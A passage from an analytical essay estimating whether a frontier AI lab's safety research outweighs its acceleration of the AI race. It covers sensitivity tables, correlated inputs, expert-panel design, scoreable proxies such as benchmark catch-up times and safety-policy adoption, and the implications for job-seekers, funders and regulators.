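The 90% interval for the net impact runs from about −1.1 to +1.0. The lab has about a 59% chance of lowering the risk, by 0.45 points on average, and a 41% chance of raising it, by 0.6 points on average.

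Many analysts would run a simulation instead of using these formulas. With 1,000 random draws, the average would have a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the expected value, so two people could run the same model on the same inputs and get estimates with opposite signs by chance.

### Which guesses decide the sign

The table shows the expected net impact when the analyst halves or doubles the top of one interval and leaves everything else alone.

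| Input changed | Top of its interval halved | Top of its interval doubled |
|---|---|---|
| S (top is 1.0) | −0.10 | +0.27 |
| P (top is 0.5) | −0.10 | +0.27 |
| M (top is 12) | +0.17 | −0.26 |
| r (top is 0.3) | +0.17 | −0.27 |

For every input, one of the two changes makes the lab harmful in expectation. A smaller change can be enough. Raising the top of r's range from 0.3 to 0.5 gives an expected impact of −0.17, and the expected impact turns negative once the mean of r exceeds 0.099, only 6% above its present value.

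Acceleration, M × r, accounts for about 73% of the variance in the net impact, S for 22% and P for 5%. Murray and colleagues suggest using this kind of analysis to decide what to study next. Acceleration contributes the most variance, but because M and r are multiplied together, learning only one of them would remove much less than 73%. Learning the exact value of M, the number of months by which the lab accelerated the race, would reduce the variance by only 18% on average, and learning r would reduce it by 22%. Removing all 73% would require knowing both.

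An input that contributes little of the variance can still change the sign of the expected value. P contributes only 5% of the variance, but doubling the top of its interval shifts its centre from 0.1 to 0.35, which moves the expected value as much as doubling the top of S does. Dropping P as unimportant would change the expected value from +0.02 to −0.08.

### Inputs that move together

The four inputs are probably not independent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the rule for the mean of a product, which for this model is

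E[M × r] = E[M] × E[r] + cov(M, r),

where the covariance, cov(M, r), is positive if M and r tend to be high together. They might be. If AI systems soon do most AI research, a small head start could grow into many months, and each of those months would leave people less time to catch mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of M and r, the expected harm from acceleration rises from 0.365 to 0.60 points and the net impact falls to −0.21. A correlation of just 0.06 is enough to make it negative.

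The correlation could also be negative. A lab might speed things up most in its early years, when models are weak and a month matters least. If the correlation is −0.5, the net impact is +0.17. Nobody is likely to know this correlation well, and most people who argue about AI labs never mention it.

Safety research (S) and acceleration (M × r) may be high together, because a lab with better models can do better safety research on them but also speeds up the race more. This correlation leaves the expected value at +0.02, because the model adds the two terms instead of multiplying them. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 1.08 to 0.94, since large harms tend to come with large benefits.

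Experts' views of the overall danger also affect several inputs at once. Someone who thinks AI is twice as dangerous would probably double both S and r, because the research could remove more risk and each month would add more. Doubling both changes the net impact to −0.06, and halving both changes it to +0.06. Two experts who agree about the lab's conduct could therefore disagree about whether its net impact is positive or negative, because one is more worried about AI in general.

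### What the model leaves out

The model counts every month of acceleration only as a loss, though earlier AI might also bring earlier cures for diseases and higher incomes. To include those benefits, the analyst must express them in the same unit as the risk. If the benefits of one month of acceleration are worth as much as a 0.05-point fall in the risk of catastrophe, the net impact rises by 3.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.2, to about +0.22. The 0.05 is a value judgement, so expertise in AI cannot supply it.

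A lognormal r can never be negative, so choosing that distribution also rules out, without any argument, the possibility that acceleration reduces risk. Some people think that arriving sooner could be safer. If there is a 10% chance that they are right, and in that case each month of acceleration removes as much risk on average as it would otherwise add, the mean of r falls by a fifth and the net impact rises to +0.09.

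The estimate also omits harms below the threshold for a catastrophe, such as fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies, as well as the ordinary benefits of the lab's products. An analyst could add a term for each, but each would bring another wide interval. It may be better to say in the estimate's title that it covers only catastrophic risk.

### Replacing the invented numbers

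To estimate these inputs for a real lab, an analyst would need a panel that neither side can easily dismiss.

1. **Write the question jointly.** Two organisers, one who thinks the lab does good and one who thinks it does harm, agree on the equation, the definition of catastrophe and the world without the lab, including what its staff would be doing there.
2. **Choose experts from opposed camps.** Each organiser picks four experts, and they agree on four more who have taken no public position. They publish how many people from each camp declined.
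3. **Declare financial ties.** Every expert lists shares, salaries, grants and close relatives at any AI company. The organisers publish the results with and without the experts who have ties.
4. **Ask separately before any discussion.** Each expert estimates all four inputs in two rounds, following the IDEA protocol, and says how they think M and r are related.
5. **Publish individual answers.** Readers get both rounds, so they can see who moved and in which direction.
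6. **Fix the pooling rule in advance.** The organisers publish the rule before anyone answers.

A reasonable pooling rule is to run the model separately on each expert's inputs, as in the ransomware study, and average the results. The organisers should report each camp's average beside the overall one.

There is some precedent for opponents working on one model. For decades, oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and government agencies disagreed about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a shared model focused the argument on specific assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations eventually supported the same plan. But the paper advocates such models, and the physical facts about an oil platform are much easier to check than the danger of a month of AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute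 brought sceptics and worried experts together for two months, their views hardly changed. Even if a panel still disagreed at the end, its work could show whether the disagreement was mainly about M, r or S.

### Proxies that someone can score

Experts can also forecast related events and record in advance what each result would mean for the model. The table gives four examples, with invented thresholds and a deadline of December 2027.

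| Question | Result | Change to the model | Expected net |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does a rival match the lab's next major model? | Under two months | Top of M falls to 6 | +0.17 |
| | Over six months | Top of M rises to 24 | −0.26 |
| How many of 11 rivals adopt a safety practice that the lab introduced? | Four or more | P becomes 0 to 0.6 | +0.22 |
| | None | P becomes −0.5 to 0.3 | −0.18 |
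| Does an outside team find that the lab's main safety method works on another company's model? | Yes | Top of S rises to 2.0 | +0.27 |
| | No | Top of S falls to 0.5 | −0.10 |
| How many of ten listed safety problems does anyone solve in a year? | Five or more | Top of r rises to 0.5 | −0.17 |
| | None | Top of r falls to 0.15 | +0.17 |

The last question is the weakest. If researchers solve safety problems quickly, losing a month should do more harm. But the problems they solve may not be the ones that would cause a catastrophe.

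Experts should also have to justify the size of each change. The original interval for M leaves an 18% chance that the lab brought AI forward by more than six months. Lowering the top of the interval to six months cuts that chance to 5%. The odds fall from 0.215 to 0.053, which is justified only if a rival is about four times as likely to match the lab quickly when M is under six months as when it is over six months. An expert who thinks a quick match is only twice as likely should end up at about 10%. Experts should record their estimates of this ratio before they learn the result.

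### Measuring how fast rivals catch up

Data for the question about rival models already exist. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure doesn't measure how long rivals take to catch up, though, because some leads end when a lab overtakes its own model. Judging by the dates, this happened to OpenAI in at least three of the six longest leads that Epoch AI lists. Its o1 passed o1-mini, GPT-5 passed o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 after 61 days. Google's Gemini 3 Pro didn't pass GPT-5 until 103 days after GPT-5's release. Using the 61 days would make OpenAI look easier to replace than it was.

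The rule also has to define what counts as a match. GPT-5 scores 150.0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scores 149.6 in one edition of the index and 149.9 in another, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds data. If a match requires an equal or higher score, Claude Opus 4.5 has never matched GPT-5, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Allowing a margin of one point would settle this case, if the analyst sets the margin beforehand and names the edition of the index.

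Converting a gap in scores into months is also hard because companies release models in jumps. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options. An analyst can compare the trailing model with the nearest leading model above it, compare it with the nearest one below it, or fit smooth lines to both groups and compare those. Of the first two methods, one overstates the gap and the other understates it.

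Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It put the average gap in scores at 8 points and compared this with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same gap could count as four months or more than eight.

The lag also depends on which rivals count. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. If there would still be several strong American companies without the lab, the relevant lag is probably weeks. If regulation or a lack of money would have stopped them too, it could be closer to a year.

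Even a well-measured lag doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and the two have almost the same score. *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after 'code red' declared* (The Independent, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI had brought the launch forward under pressure from competitors. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes an OpenAI executive who denied that Google's model had set the timing. She said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months, and outside testers had already had it for several weeks.

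Google's M is small if OpenAI would have released GPT-5.2 that month anyway, because Google's model then barely changed the frontier. But if Google's release made OpenAI hurry, the quick match is evidence that Google sped up the race, which implies a larger M. The scoring rule could count only rival models that were already in training when the lab released its own, though checking this would require company records.

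Release dates also don't show what a company has developed but not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical study of AI firms that agree to slow down, assumes that a firm's new capabilities become visible only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking the agreement more tempting, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. An analyst who sees two releases a month apart can't tell whether the companies' internal capabilities were also a month apart.

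Catch-up time also can't measure the effect of adding a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model in which each additional lab gives the others more reason to race. In that model, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing labs and coordinated ones. That figure depends on the paper's choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. But if the model is broadly right, a lab could have a large M even if a rival matched each of its AI models within a week.

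### Measuring whether rivals copy safety practices

Written safety policies are fairly easy to score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 ratings, so another team could repeat the exercise in 2027 to see what had changed.

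One of the criteria, having an executive in charge of risk, would make a good proxy. Anthropic scored 75% on it. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight companies scored zero. An analyst of Anthropic could ask experts how many of these 11 companies will reach 50% by the end of 2027. The starting point is on record and close to zero, so any change should be easy to see.

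The proxy should be a specific practice that no law requires. Adoption of a whole policy would be a poor proxy because too many other things encourage it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that have published or announced such policies, over half of them in 2025. Governments asked for these policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and California now requires large developers to publish one. A lab that wrote its policy first may deserve some of the credit, but the count doesn't show how much.

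Companies may also fail to follow the practices they write down. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, and looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation, so the scoring date matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on whether companies follow their own policies remain limited, partly because there is no standard audit. Until there is one, an analyst could give half credit for a written commitment and full credit only if an outsider has confirmed that the company follows it.

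*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) tried to score the conduct of 16 companies. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 generally did better than those that signed later. They had more time to publish evidence, but the researchers suspect that their business practices already fitted the commitments better. Similarly, the companies most willing to adopt a lab's safety practice may be those that would have done something similar anyway.

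The lab's influence could also be harmful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. This suggests that a lab that pulls ahead could make its rivals less careful even if it behaves well itself, which would lower P. But these patterns come from exploratory analysis, the data did not support the pre-registered comparison, and volunteers in a game differ greatly from company boards.

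Stelling and colleagues point out a similar danger in real policies. Several companies measure their risks relative to their competitors', so one company's lower standard could give the rest an excuse to lower theirs. A scorer should therefore count both the practices that rivals adopt after the lab does and those they drop after the lab does.

### Three summaries of the same estimate

If the inputs had come from a real panel, the organisers could publish this summary:

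We do not know whether this lab makes an AI catastrophe by 2050 more or less likely than if nobody had founded it. Our experts' answers imply a 59% chance that it lowers the risk, by an average of 0.45 percentage points, and a 41% chance that it raises the risk, by an average of 0.6 points. These figures are judgements, and a small change in our estimate of the danger from faster AI progress would reverse the overall result.

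A supporter of the lab could write this instead:

Experts' best guess is that the lab is more likely to have lowered the risk of catastrophe than raised it. Its safety research alone may have cut that risk by a percentage point.

Each number behind this version comes from the model. The writer has used the medians, left out the size of the possible harm and quoted the top of the interval for S. A critic could do the same from the other end:

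The lab may have raised the risk of catastrophe by more than a percentage point, which is equivalent to nearly nine million expected deaths. Nobody has shown that its safety work makes up for this.

The nine million figure is 1.1% of the 800 million people who would die in the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe. It uses the bottom of the 90% interval, and the top would give eight million expected lives saved. The critic's last sentence is true, but nobody has shown the opposite either.

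### Decisions that don't need the sign

A job-seeker doesn't have to know whether the whole lab is good or bad, because one person's work affects the four inputs in different proportions. Suppose a safety researcher would add 1% to S and, by making the products more useful, 0.2% to M. The expected effect is

0.01 × 0.287 − 0.002 × 0.365 ≈ +0.002 points.

An engineer who adds 1% to M and 0.2% to S has an expected effect of −0.003 points. Raising the upper end of the range for r to 0.5, or for S to 2.0, reverses neither result, though each reversed or greatly changed the conclusion about the lab. The safety job becomes harmful in expectation only if the researcher adds more than about 0.8% to M. To help judge that, an applicant could ask at an interview, for example, how often the safety team's methods go into products. These percentages should count only what the applicant would add beyond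 the next-best candidate.

A grant that expands everything the lab does by 1% has an expected benefit of 0.0002 points, while a grant that expands only its safety research by 1% has an expected benefit of 0.0029 points, about 13 times as much. The advantage disappears if the lab responds by moving its own money from safety to products. To avoid this, a funder could ask the lab to commit to maintaining its existing safety budget, or pay for the same research at a university.

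Paying for the panel, the proxies or research on r could be a better use of the money than backing or opposing the lab now. If the funder knew the true net impact and expanded the lab only when it was positive, the expected benefit of a 1% expansion would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.0027. No study could reveal that much, but the gap is wide enough that partial information could still be worth more than either grant.

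A regulator faces a different counterfactual, because it can close the lab but can't undo its founding. Suppose half of the lab's benefits and only a quarter of its acceleration are still to come. Closing it would then give up 0.143 + 0.05 points of benefit and avoid 0.091 points of harm, so the risk would rise by about 0.10 points. With different shares, closing it could lower the risk. If a regulator is going to use the results, the panel should ask experts to estimate these shares separately.

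The regulator can also look for rules that are worthwhile whichever sign the lab has. Suppose mandatory testing would make each month of acceleration 20% less dangerous but take up a tenth of the lab's safety effort. Counting only this lab, the expected gain is

0.2 × 0.365 − 0.1 × 0.287 ≈ 0.044 points.

The gain stays positive if the analyst either halves the top of r's range or doubles the top of S's, and becomes slightly negative only if the analyst does both. The regulator could adopt such a rule while the panel was still arguing about the lab, and could require every large developer to publish its own estimates of M and r. *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies' safety policies typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk. At present, a regulator therefore has nothing to compare such estimates with.
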